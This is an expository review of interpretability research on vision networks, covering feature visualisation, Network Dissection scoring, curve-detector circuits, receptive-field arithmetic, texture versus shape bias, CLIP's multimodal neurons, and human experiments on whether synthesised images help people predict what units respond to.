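To trace one activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in its layer to zero and went back down through the network, repeating three steps. The first step undoes the pooling. Max pooling discards the position of the highest value, so they recorded these positions on the way up. If a neighbourhood held the values 1, 6, 2 and 3, the returning value goes to the second position and the other three get zeros. The second step replaces negative values with zero, as the network does on the way up. The third applies the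 layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the positions that contributed to it. Reversing the first layer produces an image. They called the reversed network a deconvolutional network.

They did this for the nine strongest activations of each randomly selected channel. In layer 2, the traced images showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3, they showed textures, such as mesh, and printed text. Layer 4 channels were more specific to certain classes and responded to dog faces or birds' legs, while layer 5 channels responded to whole objects in varying poses, including dogs and keyboards. The traced images sometimes clarified what a channel responded to when the photographs alone did not. The nine patches for one layer 5 channel seemed to have nothing in common until the traced images showed that it was responding to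 the grass in the background, rather than to an object like other channels in that layer.

The traced images are clear partly because each uses pooling positions recorded from a particular photograph, and Zeiler and Fergus note that it therefore resembles a small piece of that photograph. As a check, they slid a grey square across photographs and measured the activation of the strongest layer-5 channel. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the traced image. This confirms where the channel responds, but not which features matter there, since covering a dog's face removes fur, eyes and outline together. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the class score depended most on the wheel.

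They also shifted, rescaled and rotated five images. Small changes greatly altered the first layer's activations but affected layer 7 much less. The network's output was generally not stable under rotation. $D_{\text{same}}$, from the earlier test of abstraction, therefore fell with depth for changes in position and size. The experiment did not measure $D_{\text{diff}}$, the response to a change of content.

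### GoogLeNet from edges to objects

*Feature Visualization* shows synthesised images for the channels of GoogLeNet's layers 3a to 5b. The number in a layer's name goes up after each pooling step, and the letter gives the layer's position in its group. The first layer (conv2d0), which comes before these, consists mostly of detectors for edges at particular angles and for contrasts between colours. The images for 3a show simple textures, and those for 3b show more complex but still very local ones. Complexity increases noticeably in 4a, after a pooling step, where patterns resembling bookshelves appear alongside dog eyes and birds. The images for 4b show billiard balls and trees in front of sky, and those for 4c show wheels, palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes. Particular kinds of snout appear in 4d, and many channels in 4e distinguish between animal species.

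The stages overlap a good deal. Texture detectors persist in 4e, for example for ice cream, bread and cauliflower, and parts of objects already appear in 4a. Abstraction also does not simply rise with depth, because the concepts become less clear in the last layers. Images for 5a are harder to interpret, though the channels often have specific subjects such as candles or traffic lights. In 5b, whose 1,024 channels feed the class scores, the images are "mostly nonsensical collages", and the channels no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas.

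People chose all these names by looking at pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, since the interpretation usually rests on the researchers' own inspection. For example, the 2017 article linked channel 55 of layer 4e to cats, foxes and cars, while *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* argues that the channel has no hidden common theme, because its synthesised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Mixed channels start to appear in 4d, at about the depth where the concepts become most specific. Some combine visually related things, such as satellite dishes and sombreros.

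### Scoring channels against labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of inspection to identify what neurons respond to. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, covering colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

For each channel, they ran the whole collection through the network and found the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the region above that value. The score compares this region with the region labelled as a given concept:

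$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where channel $k$ is highly active, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a region. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A channel counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

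That threshold is low. Suppose a channel's active regions cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 150, and the two share 10. The score is $10/240 \approx 0.042$, so the channel counts as a dog detector although 90% of its active area lies elsewhere. But a very selective channel can also score low. If dogs cover 5% of all pixels and the channel's most active 0.5% of pixels all fall on dogs, the score is only 0.10. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but did not change how the networks ranked.

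An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), compares the automatic labels with human labels for AlexNet, an earlier network with five convolutional layers. Raters described each channel from the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the description was valid. The table sorts the channels by the type of their accepted description.

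| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No accepted description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

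Colours and textures make up 96% of the described channels in conv1 and 18% in conv5, while the share of objects rises from 4% to 59%. This is good evidence for a general trend from colours and textures to objects, but weaker evidence that parts come before objects, because conv3 already has 109 object channels and only 13 for parts. The labels also contain obvious errors. Two channels in conv1 count as object detectors, although a filter there covers only 11 by 11 pixels, and only half the votes in a further rating round supported those two descriptions.

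The automatic labels were less convincing than the human ones, especially in early layers. Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5, compared with 82% and 91% of the human labels. One reason is that the method can only choose among the concepts in its collection. It labelled one conv4 channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Such errors make a pattern detector look like an object detector, so the layer seems more abstract than it is.

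Parts do seem to come earlier than objects in VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional layers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar score to a version trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using a segmentation model in place of human labels. In the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, the channels matched 51 object classes and 22 parts. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, they matched 28 object classes and 25 parts, the most parts in any layer. From conv5_1 to conv5_3, the number of parts falls by only three, but the number of object classes nearly doubles.

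One channel in conv5_3 responded to airplanes, although none of the training labels named an airplane. The labels did include scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", where an airplane is a useful clue. The channel's score was only 0.09, but Bau, Zhu and colleagues also tested it on images from ImageNet, which were not used to train the network. A single threshold on the channel's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. This is a much stronger test than looking at the nine photographs that activate the channel most, because it includes airplanes that barely activate it.

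According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, 193 of the 512 channels in conv5_3 of a VGG network trained on ImageNet match no labelled concept, while 91 are dog detectors. Some of the unmatched channels may respond to things that people would recognise but the collection doesn't label, and others may have no simple description.

### Do single channels matter more than mixtures of them?

In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and others found no difference in interpretability between single neurons in high layers and random combinations of neurons. Finding a concept for a single channel means less if almost any mixture of channels also seems to have one, as this result suggests.

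Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. For example, if one channel responds to dogs and another to cars, rotating them by 45 degrees produces one channel that responds to both, at 0.71 times the old strength, and another that responds positively to one and negatively to the other. Rotating back recovers the original pair, so no information is lost, but neither new channel represents a single concept.

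After a complete rotation, the new channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, but the network could still use them about as well as the originals. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers above, the rotated version reached 51.7% accuracy and the unrotated one 51.9%. Training therefore tends to line concepts up with single channels even though the classification task doesn't require it.

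The two results disagree less than they seem to. *Feature Visualization* reports that images for random directions often look meaningful, though less often than images for single channels. Szegedy's group judged sets of strongly activating images by eye, and people easily find a theme in a few pictures. Network Dissection scores a channel over the whole image collection. In one of its comparisons, a random mixture looked like a consistent head detector in its top patches but scored lower than the single channel over all images. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that a channel or mixture represents a concept. The rotation experiment compared channels only with random mixtures, so it doesn't show whether carefully chosen mixtures would be clearer than single channels.

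### Curve detectors

The best-tested stage of the progression is in GoogLeNet's layer 3b, where a group of channels responds to curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues chose these channels as a first case for the Circuits project, which studies small groups of neurons and the weights between them. Curves fall between edges, which nearly everyone accepts that networks detect, and objects such as dog heads, which many researchers doubt that networks detect.

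Several kinds of evidence indicate that these channels respond to curves at particular angles. Images synthesised for the channels show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Photographs with moderate activations tend to contain flawed curves or curves at a slightly different angle. The researchers also drew curves, varying their angle, curvature and background. Each channel fired only for curves near a particular angle, and never strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they gradually rotated a photograph that activated one channel, that channel stopped firing and the channel for the next angle started.

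The weights are independent evidence that the curve channels in 3b detect curves. Each channel receives input from smaller curve detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights from an early detector with a similar orientation lie along a curve, so the later channel adds up short pieces tangent to the curve at successive points. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there. In the next layer, channels with strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

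Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to this explanation, without any training. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as GoogLeNet's did, over a range of angles and radii. Building a working copy requires a more specific description than a label such as "curves", and testing an explanation this way does not depend on which photographs a researcher looks at.

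The Circuits researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations. Almost all the strong activations came from curves, but weak activations are far more common, and many of those patches contained no curve that a person could find. When the researchers weighted each patch by how strongly it excited the channel, full and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Tiny changes in the angle of a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues do not rule out that the channel also responds to some rare second stimulus, and they do not know what many of the smaller weights do.

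Evidence this good is rarer in later layers. *Zoom In* describes a car channel in 4c with positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. It also traces two mirrored sets of channels, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers before a later channel combines them. When the Circuits researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Both circuits support the idea that the network builds objects from parts. Oddly, the layer after 4c has no car channel of its own and spreads the car response over several channels that mainly detect dogs.

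### How depth could produce this order

Part of the explanation is geometric, since a neuron cannot respond to a whole dog if only a few pixels reach it. The number of pixels that reach a neuron is easy to calculate in VGG-16 because all its filters cover three by three positions. The network's 13 convolutional layers form five blocks of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 layers (*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018), and each block ends with max pooling over two-by-two squares.

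Let $r$ be the width of a neuron's receptive field in pixels, and $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring neurons. A layer whose filter or pooling square is $k$ positions wide, and which moves $s$ positions at a time, changes them as follows:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = s\,j$$

A single pixel has $r = 1$ and $j = 1$. The first filter gives $r = 1 + 2 = 3$ and the second $r = 5$. Pooling adds one pixel, for a width of 6, and doubles the distance between neighbours to 2. From here each filter adds four pixels instead of two, so the next two layers reach 10 and 14. Continuing in this way gives:

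| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neighbours (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5 × 5 | 1 |
| conv2_2 | 14 × 14 | 2 |
| conv3_3 | 40 × 40 | 4 |
| conv4_3 | 92 × 92 | 8 |
| conv5_1 | 132 × 132 | 16 |
| conv5_3 | 196 × 196 | 16 |

Without pooling, a neuron in the last of the 13 convolutional layers would have a receptive field of only 27 by 27 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, a dog's head 100 pixels across is too large for the receptive field of a neuron in conv3_3 but fits easily into that of a neuron in conv5_1, the layer with the most part detectors. A whole dog may need the larger field of a neuron in conv5_3.

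These widths are upper limits. With two stacked three-by-three filters, the centre pixel of the five-by-five field can influence the neuron through nine paths, and a corner pixel through only one. Pixels near the middle of the field therefore often affect the neuron more than those near the edge.

Depth also lets the network combine conditions. Suppose a wheel detector and a window detector each have an activation of 1 when their part is present and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\; a_{\text{wheel}} + a_{\text{window}} - 1.5)$ reaches 0.5 when both are present and stays at zero when only one is. A neuron in the following layer can add the outputs of a left-facing and a right-facing detector to respond to either, a kind of combination Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for complex cells. Since each layer can only add weighted inputs and set negative results to zero, a concept that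 requires several such steps needs several layers.

Late neurons need not respond to objects, because what a network learns depends heavily on its training task. *Network Dissection* shows this by comparing AlexNets with the same or nearly the same architecture trained on different tasks. Training on scenes produced the largest number of distinct detectors. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by putting the frames of a video in order, had many texture detectors in the last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

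Further training can change the concept a channel responds to. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network on scenes, 54% of the channels in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. One of the others, which had responded to white dogs, came to respond to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures, which suggests that some object detectors depend on fairly simple visual properties.

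### Texture, local shape or whole objects

In an influential 2018 paper, Robert Geirhos and others challenged the idea that late layers recognise objects by their shape. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people named the one that supplied the shape. If networks work this way in general, a late "dog" channel might mostly be detecting fur.

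Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the design. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture class. It also carried colour and pieces of outline, so a network that chose the texture class was not necessarily using texture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

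Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They tested networks and 20 people, using 800 photographs from 16 categories. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while preserving edges. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid. They reported accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of the accuracy that each network, or the participants, had on intact ones.

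A ResNet50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when image texture was weakened and 83% when images were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, but only 28% when they were cut into 36. Local shape, meaning contours and parts a few dozen pixels across, therefore seems to matter most. With 36 pieces, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the same network trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so much of the standard network's weakness came from its training rather than from convolution.

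The test does not show whether the network can do without texture because, by the researchers' own measure, smoothing left about half of the texture in place. The 80% shows only that the network tolerates weaker texture. Shuffling 36 pieces also destroys the overall shape and adds many artificial edges. But shuffling nine pieces did little harm, so most of the additional loss probably comes from cutting through the local shapes.

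The 83% figure is the harder one to reconcile with the progression from edges to objects. If the network recognises most objects with their parts in the wrong places, a channel that fires for dogs may be responding to a snout or an ear, regardless of how the parts fit together. The measurements concern the network's final answer, so they are weak evidence about any particular channel, and some of GoogLeNet's dog-head channels do depend on which way the head faces. Still, "whole object" often overstates what late channels detect. "Characteristic pieces of a dog" would fit both the shuffling results and most of the visualisations.

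### Concepts across photographs, drawings and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This version processes images with an enlarged ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They used synthesised images and dataset examples, as earlier researchers had done with GoogLeNet.

One neuron in CLIP's second-to-last layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to a picture of the written word "spider". These inputs share almost no shapes or textures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares this neuron with one in GoogLeNet that detects people. The GoogLeNet neuron responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. By the definition used here, the CLIP neuron is far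 more abstract, because it responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and text.

Since both networks are convolutional, convolution does not limit neurons to visual patterns. The most likely cause of the difference is training. A caption can contain the word "spider" whether the picture is a photograph, a drawing or a sign, so the network benefits from treating them alike. But the comparison is not controlled, because CLIP's network is also larger and has a different design.

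It is also debatable whether "spider" and "Spider-Man" form one concept or are only associated through a name. Such associations can cause errors. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, describes a "finance" neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The neuron responds too broadly to distinguish objects from written words, and writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

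Researchers have not found a neuron for every concept that CLIP recognises. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

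## Do the synthesised images help people predict what a neuron does?

People chose most names for late channels, such as "fur" and "dog head", by looking at pictures. If the pictures show what a channel detects, people who have studied them should be able to predict how the channel responds to a new photograph. Researchers have tested this since 2020 with hundreds of participants. They compared synthesised images with the photographs that activate the channel most, which are much easier to obtain.

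### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on channels inside a network. In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that excited a particular GoogLeNet channel more. One excited the channel very strongly, and the other was among the photographs that excited it least. Nine reference images with very high activations appeared on one side, and nine with very low activations on the other. The references were either synthesised with the recipe from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs, and some trials had no references.

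Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images. The synthesised images therefore helped people judge the channels, but less than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

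A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave a wider gap of 72% against 91%. The thirteen non-experts did about as well as the ten experts, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the lower figure for synthesised images. The gap remained when participants saw only one strongly exciting reference and no weakly exciting ones (64% against 73%).

The first experiment also addressed the suspicion that published visualisations come from unusually clear channels. Accuracy was slightly higher on nine channels hand-picked for their clear images than on 36 random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few channels, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

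Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because participants match them with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that a test should use natural images because researchers mainly want to explain how channels respond to them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle why the synthesised images help less. They may misrepresent the channel, or they may represent it correctly in a form that people find hard to match with a photograph. For example, people might not connect an accurate picture of fur texture with a photograph of a dog.

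### Covering part of a photograph

A synthesised image should contain only what raises the activation, for example a dog's eye without the rest of the face. This first task hardly tests that supposed advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthesised images help people learn more precisely what raises the activation.

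Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet channel, each with a plain square over a different part. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where it left the activation highest. Participants also saw nine reference images, and they chose the copy they thought excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

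The experiment had more than 12,000 trials on 18 channels from nine layers, with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers as participants. The crowd workers were right in 67% of trials with synthesised images and 60% without any reference images. Photographs, alone or mixed with synthesised images, gave almost the same accuracy as synthesised images alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, the synthesised images improved accuracy by seven percentage points in this experiment, compared with about thirty in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

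Even those seven points may not all reflect what participants learned about the channels. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible, or always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, reaches 63% without any references.

The equal scores for the different kinds of reference are harder to interpret. One group saw photographs that were blurred everywhere except in the patch that excited the channel most. These showed them directly which area mattered, yet they did no better than the others. The task may therefore be too insensitive to reveal differences between the kinds of reference. The square used in the task was also 90 pixels wide, 40% of the width of the image, and could easily cover a dog's eyes and snout together. The task therefore could not show whether synthesised images help people tell an eye from a face, which was the advantage in question.

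### Nine networks and harder pairs

Both experiments used only GoogLeNet, for which *Feature Visualization* had developed its recipe. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same choice between two photographs to test 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers completed 133,310 trials, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

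Seven of the networks were convolutional, and people judged them with both synthesised images and photographs. The other two were vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other as part of a CLIP model. People judged units from their feed-forward layers with photographs only. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected the existing method for synthesising images for transformers because one of its steps adds so much noise that the search becomes almost random. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether synthesised images help people understand transformers.

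For the convolutional networks, the researchers tuned the synthesis separately for each unit until the images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the collection. Weak activation, which Görgün and colleagues later found in many synthesised images, therefore cannot explain the poor results.

People were right in about 80% of trials with photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, whether it had more weights, more training data or a different architecture. The researchers decided before the experiment that ten percentage points was the smallest difference that would matter in practice, so smaller differences may well exist.

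Synthesised images helped people less than photographs did for all seven convolutional networks. They worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but even there photographs helped much more. People also seemed poor at judging when they had understood a synthesised image. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network, but with synthesised images this was true of two networks at most.

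Later units may respond to more abstract concepts, which could make them harder to recognise or easier to name. Borowski and colleagues found fairly high accuracy in most layers of GoogLeNet. In the larger study, how well people did depended little on a layer's depth, except in the two CLIP networks, where later layers were clearly easier. One of these networks is convolutional and the other is a transformer, so the pattern more likely comes from CLIP's training than from the architecture. CLIP's "spider" neuron, which is near the end of its network, also fits this pattern.

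So far, every pair had combined one of the most exciting photographs with one of the least exciting. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested harder pairs on units from an ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50. They kept the same references but took the more exciting photograph from the 99th percentile of activations and the less exciting one from the corresponding point near the bottom. Accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. Accuracy with photographs as references also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

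This is the most damaging result for the synthesised images, because most ordinary dog pictures will not be among a dog detector's few strongest inputs. It does not imply that weaker activations mean something different. The activation distributions the researchers inspected tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, which suggests that strong and moderate activations belong to one continuous response. But a smooth distribution could still include responses to a second, rarer stimulus. The harder trials included neither vision transformer.

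### Correct answers without knowing the feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants often succeed by elimination. In their example, the reference images that excite a unit least make it obvious that it doesn't detect corn. A participant can then reject the photograph that resembles those images without knowing what the unit does respond to.

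To measure this effect, they repeated the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the ranking of 50,000, which reveal little about the unit. If people needed to know what excites the unit, they should have been right half the time. Instead, 62 people were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials, and 46 people were right 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials.

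The two networks therefore have different baselines, and comparing raw accuracy favours ResNet-50. The table shows two corrections. The first subtracts the baseline, as Colin and colleagues do. The second assumes that a participant either recognises the feature and answers correctly, or uses elimination and is right at the baseline rate. If $k$ is the share of trials with recognition and $b$ is the baseline, accuracy is $k + (1-k)\,b$, which gives $k = (\text{accuracy} - b)/(1 - b)$.

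| Network | Accuracy with real references | Baseline | Accuracy minus baseline | Estimated recognition $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

Subtraction puts the transformer ahead, while the other correction leaves the networks practically tied. Each baseline is also uncertain by about two points, so it is safer to conclude that the convolutional network's original three-point lead is not evidence that its units are easier to understand.

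Elimination may also have contributed to the advantage of photographs over synthesised images, because weakly exciting photographs are probably easier to recognise than synthesised images of what a channel responds to least. But it cannot explain the whole advantage, because photographs still gave better results when Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly exciting reference and no weakly exciting ones.

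People can also choose correctly while holding a wrong idea of what the unit detects. Suppose a channel responds to fur texture and someone takes it for a dog-head detector. They will still correctly pick a poodle over a bridge. Showing them a hairless dog next to a spoon with the colour and texture of fur would expose the mistake, but such pairs are rare when the images come from opposite ends of the activation range. High accuracy in these experiments therefore shows that people can tell a unit's strongest inputs from its weakest. It is weak evidence that the unit fires *only* for dogs, and no evidence that the network uses it to recognise them.

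### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. In the "where" task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the "what" task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, trained on large collections for general use. CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images and text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone. The researchers tested latents that sparse autoencoders had found in the last layer, rather than single neurons. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they chose the three latents that contributed most to the predicted class.

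For each latent, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly excited it, and heatmaps showing where it responded in those photographs. The experiment therefore does not show how much the synthesised image contributed. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

They scored a click by comparing it with the latent's heatmap for the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph where the heatmap value is lower than at the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share where it is lower than the heatmap's average. The score is

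$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a latent responds to a small area, so that 80% of the photograph lies below the average value. A click on a point with a higher value than 95% of the photograph scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.2 = 0.875$. A click on a point of exactly average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. However, random clicks would have a mean score of 0.35, because four out of five would land below the average value and have a mean score of 0.25, while the rest would have a mean score of 0.75. The scale is therefore slightly harsher on latents that respond to small areas.

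They scored the descriptions on two measures. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and patches from the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The table gives the results, with the "where" score multiplied by 100.

| Model | "Where" score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
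|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S (small) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of its size on both clicks and descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2, although their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether people have understood a feature, as it was with synthesised images in the earlier study.

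Colin and colleagues attribute the supervised models' advantage mainly to locality, the degree to which a latent responds to a small part of the image. They measured it on heatmaps with

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\|x\|_1$ the sum of their values and $\|x\|_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, $H$ is 1 if only one is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are equally active. Across the six models, average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score and 0.99 with plausibility. If a latent responds to a wheel, people can point at the wheel and name it, but if it responds across half a street scene, they have to guess what the parts of that area have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher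 than DINOv2 on the "where" task.

People also understood a model's latents better when the model grouped objects into broad categories much as people do. A model's accuracy at classifying or segmenting images did not significantly predict how well people understood its latents. But with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could miss statistical significance, and locality and human-like categories may occur together for some other reason. In their study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no similar link in individual convolutional units. How sharply a unit's activation stood out from its surroundings hardly predicted whether people understood it.

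The size of the supervised models' advantage also depends on how the researchers made the heatmaps. With a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 on the "where" task shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the small supervised model fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The photographs, the data for the sparse autoencoders and the classes used to choose the latents also all came from ImageNet, which may favour models trained to predict labels of this kind. All six networks are vision transformers, so the choice between convolution and attention can't explain the large differences between them, which most likely come from training.

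### Scores without human judges

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the choice between two photographs with DreamSim, a program trained to rate the similarity of images as people do. Let $q_+$ be the photograph that excites the unit more and $q_-$ the other one, and let $E_+$ and $E_-$ be the strongly and weakly exciting references. The program computes the average similarity $s(q, E)$ of each photograph to each set of references, and from these the probability of a correct choice:

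$$P = \sigma\Big(c\,\big[s(q_+,E_+) - s(q_+,E_-) - s(q_-,E_+) + s(q_-,E_-)\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a constant fitted to some of the human results. The average over 20 pairs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The scores closely match human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. For individual units, noise in the human data would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be very easy or very hard. When they tested 236 people on these units, people did much better on the ones predicted to be easy.

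The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. GoogLeNet came first, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. Most of the difference between models came from units that scored only slightly above chance. Across the models, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. The final drop recalls GoogLeNet's layer 5b, where the synthesised images are mostly incoherent collages.

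However, elimination can raise this score, just as it can help people in the human task. If the references in $E_+$ are uninformative, both photographs resemble them about equally and those two terms cancel. The remainder, $s(q_-,E_-) - s(q_+,E_-)$, is positive whenever the least exciting photographs look alike. The ranking of the 835 models therefore has the baseline problem that Colin and colleagues later measured in people. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units respond strongly to colour.

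DreamSim compares pictures without forming a hypothesis about the unit, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. People may therefore also solve much of the task by visual matching. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts that could inflate automatic scores for language models.

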